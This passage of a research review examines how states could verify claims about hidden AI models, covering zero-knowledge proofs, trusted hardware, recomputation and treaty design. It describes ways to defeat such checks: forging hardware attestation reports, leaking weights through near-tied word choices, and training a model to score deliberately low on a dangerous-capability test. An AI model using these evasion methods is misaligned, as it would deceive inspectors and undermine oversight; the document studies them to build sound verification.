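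Song's external-seed mode is a less demanding compromise, in which the randomness for choosing samples comes from outside. Song assumes at most $2^{30}$ draws in this mode instead of $2^{64}$, so 51 samples from each part are enough instead of 105, and proving takes roughly half as long. The chance of accepting a seriously non-compliant reply is at most about one in a million. The external seed restricts retries, but a proof that derives its other questions from a hash still has the weakness that Khovratovich and colleagues exposed.

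A hostile inspector could also misuse live questions. Many protocols are zero-knowledge only if the questions are truly random, and a rival might choose them to extract information about $W$, much as the cheating verifier sent the number 42. The two sides can prevent this by drawing each question jointly:

1. The inspector picks a random number and sends a commitment to it.
2. The owner sends a random number of its own.
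3. The inspector reveals its number, and the sum of the two is the question.

If either side picks at random, the sum is random. As with SecureCROWN, a record of an ordinary live exchange does not convince third parties. But if both sides sign the jointly drawn questions and the answers, other states can accept the record unless they suspect the two rivals colluded. Governments could also take the questions from a public source of randomness, but some proposed sources, such as blockchain data, can be slightly manipulated.

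### AI-assisted cryptanalysis

In 2026, AI systems began to find attacks that human experts had missed. In July, Anthropic published an attack by its unreleased model Claude Mythos on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, points out that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack still takes exponential time. But it roughly halves the number of bits of security, which is a severe loss because a scheme that should take $2^{128}$ steps to break would take about $2^{64}$. Green is most concerned that the attack only extends well-known tools, because that makes this kind of work especially suitable for AI.

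Martin reports that false claims that someone had broken RSA encryption spread on social media in November. None of the proof systems in the table relies on factoring, the problem behind RSA, so even a real break of RSA would not by itself weaken them.

The result Anthropic actually released at the end of the month was an AI-discovered quantum attack on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that against current US standards the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Martin's article puts the number of operations at many times the number of atoms in the universe. But CIRG expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better attacks that run on ordinary computers, and its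 other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. A lattice-based proof system that uses structure for speed therefore has a less certain future than it had in October.

These attacks leave hash-based proofs and, for now, elliptic-curve proofs intact. They matter more because they suggest that the owner of a frontier model may also have the best AI cryptanalyst. Claude Mythos found the HAWK attack before the model's release. An inspector from a state with weaker models would have to judge the proofs without knowing what the owner's models had discovered.

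CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that users can replace a scheme quickly. Combining proofs strengthens soundness but can weaken secrecy. If an inspector demands both a hash-based and a lattice-based proof of the same statement, a cheating owner has to break both, but a rival who wants the weights needs to break only one, because each proof depends on the same $W$. Two proofs are therefore a clear gain only if each hides the weights unconditionally, or if the owner is willing to trust both assumptions for as long as the weights must stay secret.

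## When would trusted hardware or recomputation serve better?

Trusted hardware is the better choice when the inspector distrusts the model's owner but trusts whoever holds the machines, because it avoids most of the computation that zero-knowledge proofs need. Between rival states, the owner usually holds the machines, and since 2025 researchers have shown that anyone who holds them can cheaply forge the evidence the hardware produces. Recomputation can work between rivals if they agree to do it in a building that both guard.

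Suppose an owner has committed to a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick and claims that it answered 10,000 given prompts, with each prompt and reply totaling 1,024 tokens. Proving this in zero knowledge takes about 26 GPU-hours at FlashProve's speed. The inspector has to trust a hardness assumption and the verifier program, and learns the model's architecture but nothing more about the weights.

### Remote attestation

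A trusted execution environment keeps a program's data out of reach of the person who operates the computer. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program is running there. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the hardware features that remote attestation needs.

1. The chip maker puts a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it.
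2. The owner loads a program that runs the model. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the result is called the measurement.
3. While the program runs, the processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory, so the operator sees only ciphertext.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement. On recent Nvidia hardware, the GPU adds a report of its own and releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of signatures checks out, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).
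5. The inspector checks the signatures against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that both sides have read.

If that program refuses to start unless the weights match $c$, and signs every reply, the inspector has to check one report and 10,000 signatures, which takes seconds. The inspector can also encrypt the prompts so that only the protected program can read them, and could then reuse secret test questions, which zero-knowledge proofs do not allow. But the encrypted connection is a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a different machine.

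Attestation shows which code the owner loaded, but not whether that code is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code at the AI provider NEAR AI through a flaw in the model-serving software inside the protected machine. A measurement taken at launch would not reveal such an intrusion. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) also describes a breach at another provider, Phala, where the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

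### Forging the report

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a device that sits between the processor and its memory and costs less than 1,000 dollars. When Intel's software signs a report, it generates a secret one-time number and processes it a few bits at a time, fetching a table entry for each group. The attackers work out the ciphertext of every entry in advance and then watch which one the processor fetches. With groups of four bits, for example, fetching entry 11 means those bits are 1011. Anyone who knows the whole number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature.

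Chuang and colleagues recovered a key from a single signature and could then sign any report on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without protection. An owner who did the same could sign 10,000 replies from any model.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges a report without stealing a key. A device built from $159 of parts makes selected writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption does not record when the data was written. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to replace the measurement of their own rogue program with that of a trusted one, and the chip signed the false measurement with its genuine key. An attacker needs one short visit to install the device and does the rest in software. Battering RAM, an earlier device from KU Leuven,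 cost under 50 euros. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's system that needs no device, because a malicious operator can reroute the security processor's memory traffic and then forge valid reports.

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for that reason. Intel maintained a similar position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm took the same view of Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot repair the memory encryption in current chips.

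### Why a state that holds the chip is the hard case

For a company that rents computers, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) offers a reasonable defence. Each organisation signs a list of the chips in its own guarded data centres. A customer checks the chip's identity in the attestation report against the list, which adds about 5 milliseconds, and rejects reports from chips that aren't on it, such as one in an attacker's own machine. The paper explicitly states that the defence does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's machines.

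When a state is the owner, the organisation under suspicion also signs the list. De Meulemeester and colleagues name insiders, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as ways to get physical access. A state has all three, and it can practise on identical machines for years before anyone inspects the real one.

Inspectors also have to trust the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese inspector of an American lab would rely on certificates from firms that the US government can pressure. An American inspector of a Chinese lab that uses the same chips would rely on hardware that China physically holds. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using it for AI governance.

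### Recomputation under joint guard

Recomputation means running the model again on the recorded prompts and comparing the results. Since the model has to stay hidden, this has to happen where the inspector can see the verdict but not the weights.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for collecting the records. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world hash the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides a light signal between two fibres, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes.

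Later, the inspector picks records at random, and the owner must produce the matching data in a guarded facility with no outside connection. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that several different machines repeat the calculation there. Each side distrusts any chip it did not make domestically, even after inspection, and uses its own small devices to compare results and control what leaves the room.

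FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as long as a normal pass over the same text, so rerunning all 10,000 requests would take only about 22 GPU-minutes. Checking them all makes more sense than sampling, because 3,200 random checks would miss a single false record 68 per cent of the time. Sampling becomes worthwhile for a larger service, where the same number of checks has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if one in 1,000 is false.

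Recomputation can also support the claim that a data centre runs no undeclared models, which zero-knowledge proofs cannot. The devices record all traffic, so the inspector can ask the owner to account for every output that left the data centre, which makes it harder to run an undeclared model there. This does not help with a data centre that the state has hidden.

The design's weakest point is secrecy, because the weights have to enter the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the need for access to the owner's code a major downside, because a government might guard such information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The design also hasn't been physically tested. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Oxford Martin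 AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) nevertheless suggests that states could build a mutually verified data centre within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### When a rerun does not match exactly

Rerunning a prompt often gives a different reply even when no one cheats. Floating-point results depend on the order of additions, which changes with the load on the server. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt with no random word choice produced 80 different replies.

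*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a statistical test. A language model can choose words at random by adding a random number to each word's score and taking the word with the highest total. If the owner and the checker use the same random seed, they should choose the same word. Suppose "high" scores 2.0 and "low" scores 1.8, and the seed gives them the random numbers 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the reply should contain "low". If the owner reports "high", its total is 0.2 below the highest, a far larger gap than rounding normally causes. The test averages these gaps over many words.

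More than 98 per cent of words matched on an honest rerun. With 300 tokens of output, the test distinguished a model from its 4-bit copy almost perfectly. A second test, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens but does not show that the model wrote the text. An owner could write any text, run it through the declared model and submit the resulting values, which would match perfectly.

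Both tests need a trusted copy of the model, so if the weights are hidden, the checker would have to work in the guarded facility or in protected hardware. The tests also tolerate honest mismatches, which an owner could exploit to leak data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among words that would all pass. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes every run identical would close this channel, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for a large production model.

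### Test tokens that the provider cannot see

In private inference, a provider runs a model on a prompt that it cannot read, for example through a joint computation like SecureCROWN's. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to check that the provider runs the declared model. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in the prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the real text, and uses a table prepared earlier to look up the scores that the declared model should give them. The provider can't tell the test tokens from the real ones, so if it ran a cheaper model on the prompt, the test tokens' scores would be wrong.

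The scores identify a model precisely. Scores from honest reruns differed by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. On one pass of a model with 7 billion weights, a variant that adds noise was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system Pal and colleagues compared it with. That comparison predates FlashProve, so the advantage may have disappeared.

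The method assumes public weights and a table from a trusted party, but the owner of a hidden model could instead build the table and prove its entries once in zero knowledge. In the basic protocol, a provider that falsifies the scores at one position out of 1,027 escapes detection with probability 1,024/1,027, or 99.7 per cent. This gap matters more for states than for companies. Pal and colleagues note that a provider that skips one token saves almost no computation, but a state may want to change one word of a reply whether or not that saves computation.

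The table compares the methods on the claim about the 10,000 prompts.

| Method | What the inspector has to trust | What the owner discloses | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A hardness assumption, the verifier program | Architecture | 26 GPU-hours | Covers a whole-number copy of the model |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, the holder of the machine | The program that runs the model | Almost none | Forged reports |
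| Recomputation | The guards, the building, its own devices | Weights and code, inside the building only | 22 GPU-minutes per run | Leaks from the building |
| Statistical checks | A reference copy of the model | Weights, to whoever runs the check | 22 GPU-minutes | Swaps between nearly tied words |
| Hidden test tokens | The table of expected scores | The model's scores at every position | Unmeasured at this size | One falsified position |

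### How ready the methods are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use as currently deployable, near-term (two to three years), requiring R&D (five to ten years) or speculative. It rated attested hardware as near-term because the technology exists but AI providers have not built it into their services. Five months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had rated it a step lower, mainly because protected computing did not yet work across many GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell systems now encrypt the links between GPUs.

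Ansari's paper, dated 10 September 2026, rated zero-knowledge inference "requires R&D" because proofs for frontier models took far too much computation. FlashProve came about two months later. It takes 72 times the GPU time of a normal pass, which is still too slow to cover every reply of a large service, so the rating remains fair for that use. The rating is out of date for a random sample of short requests, because the technology exists and needs scaling up, which is Ansari's definition of near-term. FlashProve does not yet handle long texts, random word choice or models that run in floating point.

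Some of the earlier pessimism also came from assuming that each token of a reply needs its own pass. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights, which multiplies the time to prove one pass by 2,000. One pass can cover the whole reply, as in DeepProve, so the real figure is far lower.

Ansari also found that none of the twenty methods was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Faster proofs do not change this conclusion if the state uses a model it never declared.

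### Combining the methods

Attested hardware could cover every reply while zero-knowledge proofs cover a random sample. The owner's chips sign all 10,000 replies, the inspector then picks 1,000 at random, and the owner proves those in about 2.6 GPU-hours. If the hardware is sound, the guarantee covers every reply. If the owner has extracted the signing key, the sample still limits how many replies the owner can forge without being caught. An owner who forged 100 replies would go undetected with a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and one who forged ten would go undetected 35 per cent of the time. Forging ten a month for a year would go undetected about 3 times in a million.

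Both kinds of evidence must refer to the same commitment. The service must also run the integer version of the model, unless the inspector allows a small distance between that version and the floating-point original, as Guo and colleagues do.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, which runs the main computation outside protected hardware. The owner splits the model's layers into blocks and commits to hashes of the values passed between blocks. The client later checks only a small part of the work, choosing which layers or training steps to examine.

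Recorded hashes also let an inspector get stronger evidence later. Cankaya would begin with recomputation in the guarded facility and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become the better option. An owner who tampered with the facility to get a false result accepted would risk exposure, because the inspector could later demand a zero-knowledge proof of the same record.

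## Could such proofs serve as evidence under a treaty?

Zero-knowledge proofs could serve as evidence about a state's declared models if the treaty expresses its rules as calculations on those models. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, where inspectors want to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead but its owner cannot let them learn the design.

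### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A state that promises to dismantle warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. A neutron image would expose a fake, but it would also expose the design of a real warhead. Earlier proposals used an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged it.

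In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed never recording the secret. They illustrate this with an owner who has two bags of 137 marbles and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. The owner prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts them. The owner then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If both buckets now hold 5,341 marbles, the bags matched, but the inspector can't work out the 137 without knowing that the buckets started with 5,204. If the bags held 137 and 130, the owner would have to hide the difference by putting seven extra marbles in one bucket of a pair, and the inspector would have only a one in ten chance of leaving that pair uncounted.

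*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) develops the method for warheads, and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors contain a material in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to leave 700 bubbles in one detector. The owner exposes that detector to neutrons beforehand until it holds 500. After the inspection it holds about 1,200, the number the beam would leave in a fresh detector with nothing in the way. All the other detectors also end at about 1,200, so the image is blank apart from random noise of about 35 bubbles. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles would bring the total to about 1,300.

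An owner could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake warhead, so the inspector randomly assigns the prepared sets of detectors to the objects. Suppose there is one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, and the owner brings one set that matches the reference and nine that match the fakes. The set that matches the reference is assigned to it one time in ten. Otherwise at least one object is measured with the wrong set, and Philippe and colleagues assume that the measurement misses this 10 per cent of the time. The owner escapes detection with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, and three independent repeats reduce that to under 1 per cent.

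Philippe and colleagues tested blocks of aluminium and steel cubes, not plutonium or uranium, under a metal hood, with seven detectors. The matching block produced a flat image, and three altered blocks stood out clearly. In a fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a result that extreme would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. They suggest a stricter criterion or more tests. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, decades of research have not produced a fully formulated optimal protocol.

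### What carries over to neural networks

Zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks follow the same order of moves as nuclear arms inspections. The owner first fixes the detectors, or the commitment to the weights, and then the inspector makes a random choice. Both also involve vetting the equipment. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector builds detectors with an optical pattern that is hard to copy and records the pattern in advance. The owner X-rays the detectors and destroys a random sample to make sure nothing is hidden inside. Two governments can vet a verifier program more easily, because each can read the source code and compile it at home.

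When inspectors test a warhead with neutrons, the neutrons pass through the warhead itself. A proof about a network concerns only the numbers that its owner entered into a program, and those could come from a model that the owner never uses. Networks are also easier to copy than warheads. A state has to build a fake warhead to hand one over, but it can copy a network by transferring a file.

The warhead protocol also needs a genuine warhead as a reference. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes how inspectors could get one by arriving unannounced at a missile base, picking a weapon at random and keeping it under joint guard. Finding the weapon there is good evidence that it is real, since a state has little reason to arm its missiles with fakes. The location of a network's weights offers no similar evidence, and the nearest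 equivalent is a proof that the committed weights produced a reply the owner already sells to customers. This works for a public service but not for a model that a ministry runs privately.

The template approach matches an object to a reference. The alternative is to check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues warn that once the parties have set such thresholds, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. A limit on a test score has the same weakness, because an owner who knows the limit can train a model to score just below it.

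### Certificates for guaranteed safe AI

A treaty might require more than a test score. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes AI systems produce a mathematical guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within that world model.

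Suppose a hidden network controls the gate of a dam. Each hour, the river raises the water level by $w$ metres and the network lowers it by $u$ metres, so the level goes from $h$ to $h + w - u$. The world model contains this equation and the assumption that $w$ is never more than 2. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100. The certificate, for a dam that starts at or below 100, has two cases:

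- If $h$ is 98 or less, the level rises by at most 2, so it ends at 100 or less whatever the network does.
- If $h$ is between 98 and 100, the level does not rise, provided that the network releases at least 2 metres.

Only the proviso in the second case depends on the weights $W$. It is a region claim, $f_W(h) \geq 2$ for every $h$ between 98 and 100. The owner can prove it with a system like PANDA, which proves CROWN certificates for hidden networks. A rival state can then read the world model, the specification and the two cases, and check the proof without seeing $W$.

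*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a more general version of the same division. Model checking is a way of proving that a system meets a specification in every possible run. In the paper's method, the specification and the certificate are public, and the owner proves that the certificate is valid for the secret system. The public part may still reveal something about the system, as in the dam example, where the rival learns how the network behaves near the top.

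### One exchange between two governments

Suppose two states agree that neither will release a model that correctly answers at least 40 per cent of a set of questions about chemical weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. One state has a new model and wants to show the other that the model scores below the limit.

1. The states write the statement. The owner will claim, "I know weights $W$ such that $c$ is a commitment to $W$, and the network with these weights answers fewer than 800 of the 2,000 drawn questions correctly." They must already agree on the instructions before each question, the number format and how much of the network's layout the owner will disclose. They also need a rule about the questions. The inspector writes 100,000 and publishes a hash of each, but an inspector who wanted the model to fail could write easy ones. The states could require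 that an agreed public model score within a set range on the drawn questions.
2. Both sides audit the verifier. Each compiles the program from the same source code and tries it on valid files and on deliberately false ones. They must already agree on the proof system, and so on its hardness assumption, and on the software that turns the network's layout into a circuit. If the system needs a trusted setup, they must run it jointly.
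3. The owner commits. It signs and dates $c$, and the inspector countersigns. They must already agree on the deadline, on whether the commitment also covers the system prompt and filter, and on how long the owner has to keep the weights.
4. The two sides draw the questions from joint random numbers, with the inspector committing to its number first. With a pool of 100 questions, the numbers 61 and 87 add up to 148, which selects question 48. The inspector then reveals only the 2,000 drawn questions and keeps the other 98,000 for later. The states must already agree on what happens if someone abandons a draw, because an inspector could otherwise keep restarting until the draw contained easy questions.
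5. The owner runs the model and proves the result. With 1,024 tokens per question, a model like Llama 4 Maverick would need about 5 GPU-hours at FlashProve's speed, and the files would take up 38 gigabytes. The states must already agree on a deadline, on whether a late proof counts as a failure, and on whether the owner may hide the individual answers, which takes an extra proof.
6. The inspector checks the files, which takes about 9 hours on one machine. Other states can check them too. The two governments must already agree on what follows a rejection. A bug can cause one, so the first response should be a second attempt with the same weights and questions.
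7. The states repeat the checks for each new version of the model, and the owner proves a random sample of its replies to customers. The states must already agree on which changes count as a new version and on how many replies to sample.

A model that would answer 45 per cent of the whole pool correctly has about a 3 in a million chance of scoring below 40 per cent on the 2,000 drawn questions, so luck is not a serious problem in this exchange. An owner who wants to cheat would do better to train the model to perform badly on chemistry, or to keep a stronger model undeclared.

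For the sixth step, a treaty could borrow from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which lists responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. The inspecting side can ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of some computers, or impose a partial penalty.

### Which treaty claims can a proof support?

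According to Xia and colleagues, existing proof systems cover three kinds of claim: that a committed model produced an output, that a training step followed the declared procedure, and that a training run has a stated property. The table applies these categories to claims a treaty might contain.

| Claim | Can a proof support it? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A declared model wrote this reply | Now | Short texts, whole-number copy of the model |
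| A declared model scored below a limit | Now | Commitment before the questions |
| A declared model's perplexity is above a floor | Now | Agreed texts and units |
| A declared filter passed this reply | Now | The filter needs its own commitment |
| A state shares the best of its declared models | Now | Same test for every declared model |
| A training run used only the declared data and computation | In principle | Nobody has proved a full frontier run |
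| A large control network keeps a modelled system within limits | In principle | Bounds too loose for large networks |
| A state has no undeclared models or data centres | No | No commitment to prove anything about |
| A state has stopped developing a model | No | Work can continue on other machines |
| A model cannot help anyone build a weapon | No | No known short witness |
| The treaty's limits prevent the harm | No | Not a fact about a computation |

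Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared computing matches the owner's description, that the declared models and data have the required properties, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no data centres are hidden. Zero-knowledge proofs help with the first two. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting a false test score and a 30 per cent chance of detecting a hidden data centre, better proofs of test scores leave the chance of catching such a state at about 30 per cent.

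For the other tasks, Baker and colleagues rely on six layers of evidence: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. To keep secrets safe, they propose protected hardware or computers that both sides guard.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the training itself and objected that the owner would lose the secrecy of the architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues respond with a design that would slow training by an estimated 2 to 10 per cent. The owner commits to the data, the starting weights and the architecture, then publishes hashes of intermediate values as training runs. A device on the network cables hashes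 the traffic between machines. An auditor picks steps at random, and the owner reruns each one and proves in zero knowledge that it matches the hashes and the traffic. The proof would check the GPUs' actual floating-point arithmetic rather than a whole-number copy of it.

The two overhead figures measure different things, since the 2 to 10 per cent covers the burden on the training run but not the work of producing the proofs. The design also proves only a sample of training steps. Like spot checks on customer replies, this would detect widespread departures from the procedure but probably miss rare ones. Sampling is therefore enough to enforce a limit on total computation, but not to rule out a few steps on forbidden data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years of June 2026. Their figures are estimates, and the design does not yet cover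 mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for frontier models.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use "zero-knowledge" loosely for any check that leaks no secrets. They suggest protected hardware for verifying evaluations between states, and say that giving inspectors physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. They warn that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, so the parties may be unable to verify many important properties even if they solve the security problems. The chemistry test above has this weakness, because a valid proof of a 35 per cent score does not establish that the questions measure the danger.

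Anthropic's claim for FlashProve is that proofs of outputs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with pacing requirements. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence. Such proofs would not be enough on their own. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland wants companies to report how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. A proof of each customer reply could support the customer share of such a report, but it could not show what the remaining chips were doing.

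### The sceptics' case and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs will not give strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world, because someone has to establish that the symbols in a proof describe reality. In the dam example, the certificate guarantees nothing if a record flood raises the water by 3 metres in an hour or if a sensor reads 97 when the level is 99. The threats that worry people most are far harder to model than a dam. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any existing simulation. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier soon enough to help, and argues that a physical system would still need continuing inspection to confirm that it matches its description.

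Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model need not be exact. It can allow for a wide range of outcomes, as the dam model does by assuming only that $w$ is at most 2, and a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when conditions leave that range. For the dam, the gate would open fully as soon as the inflow exceeded 2 metres an hour. This helps if a safe fallback exists and the monitor acts in time. Developers can also choose a narrower specification. For a DNA synthesiser, they could prove that it makes only sequences on an approved list, rather than that every sequence it makes is harmless. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, but the proof would not depend on a model of the body.

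Dickson's doubt that AI would help has held up only in part. AI agents have since written millions of lines of machine-checked proof about the software behind Signal, so the labour of proving things about programs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. But this does little for the model of the human body, which lacks data and understanding more than proofs.

The objection is weakest against the claims that proofs can support now. A claim such as "These weights scored below 40 per cent on these questions" describes a computation and needs no world model. Dickson's point about inspection still applies to the computers, because a government has to know which machines run the committed weights. Inspectors would still need to visit a data centre, although proofs can reduce what they need to see there.

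### What current agreements ask for

No current international accord or announced US-China arrangement calls for zero-knowledge proofs about AI models. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for training computation, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that it relies on developers' own reports. None of the four AI vendors that Ansari examined in September 2026 offered such proofs as a product.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Writing as a non-expert, David (in Somerville) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would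 allow the data centres to reopen.
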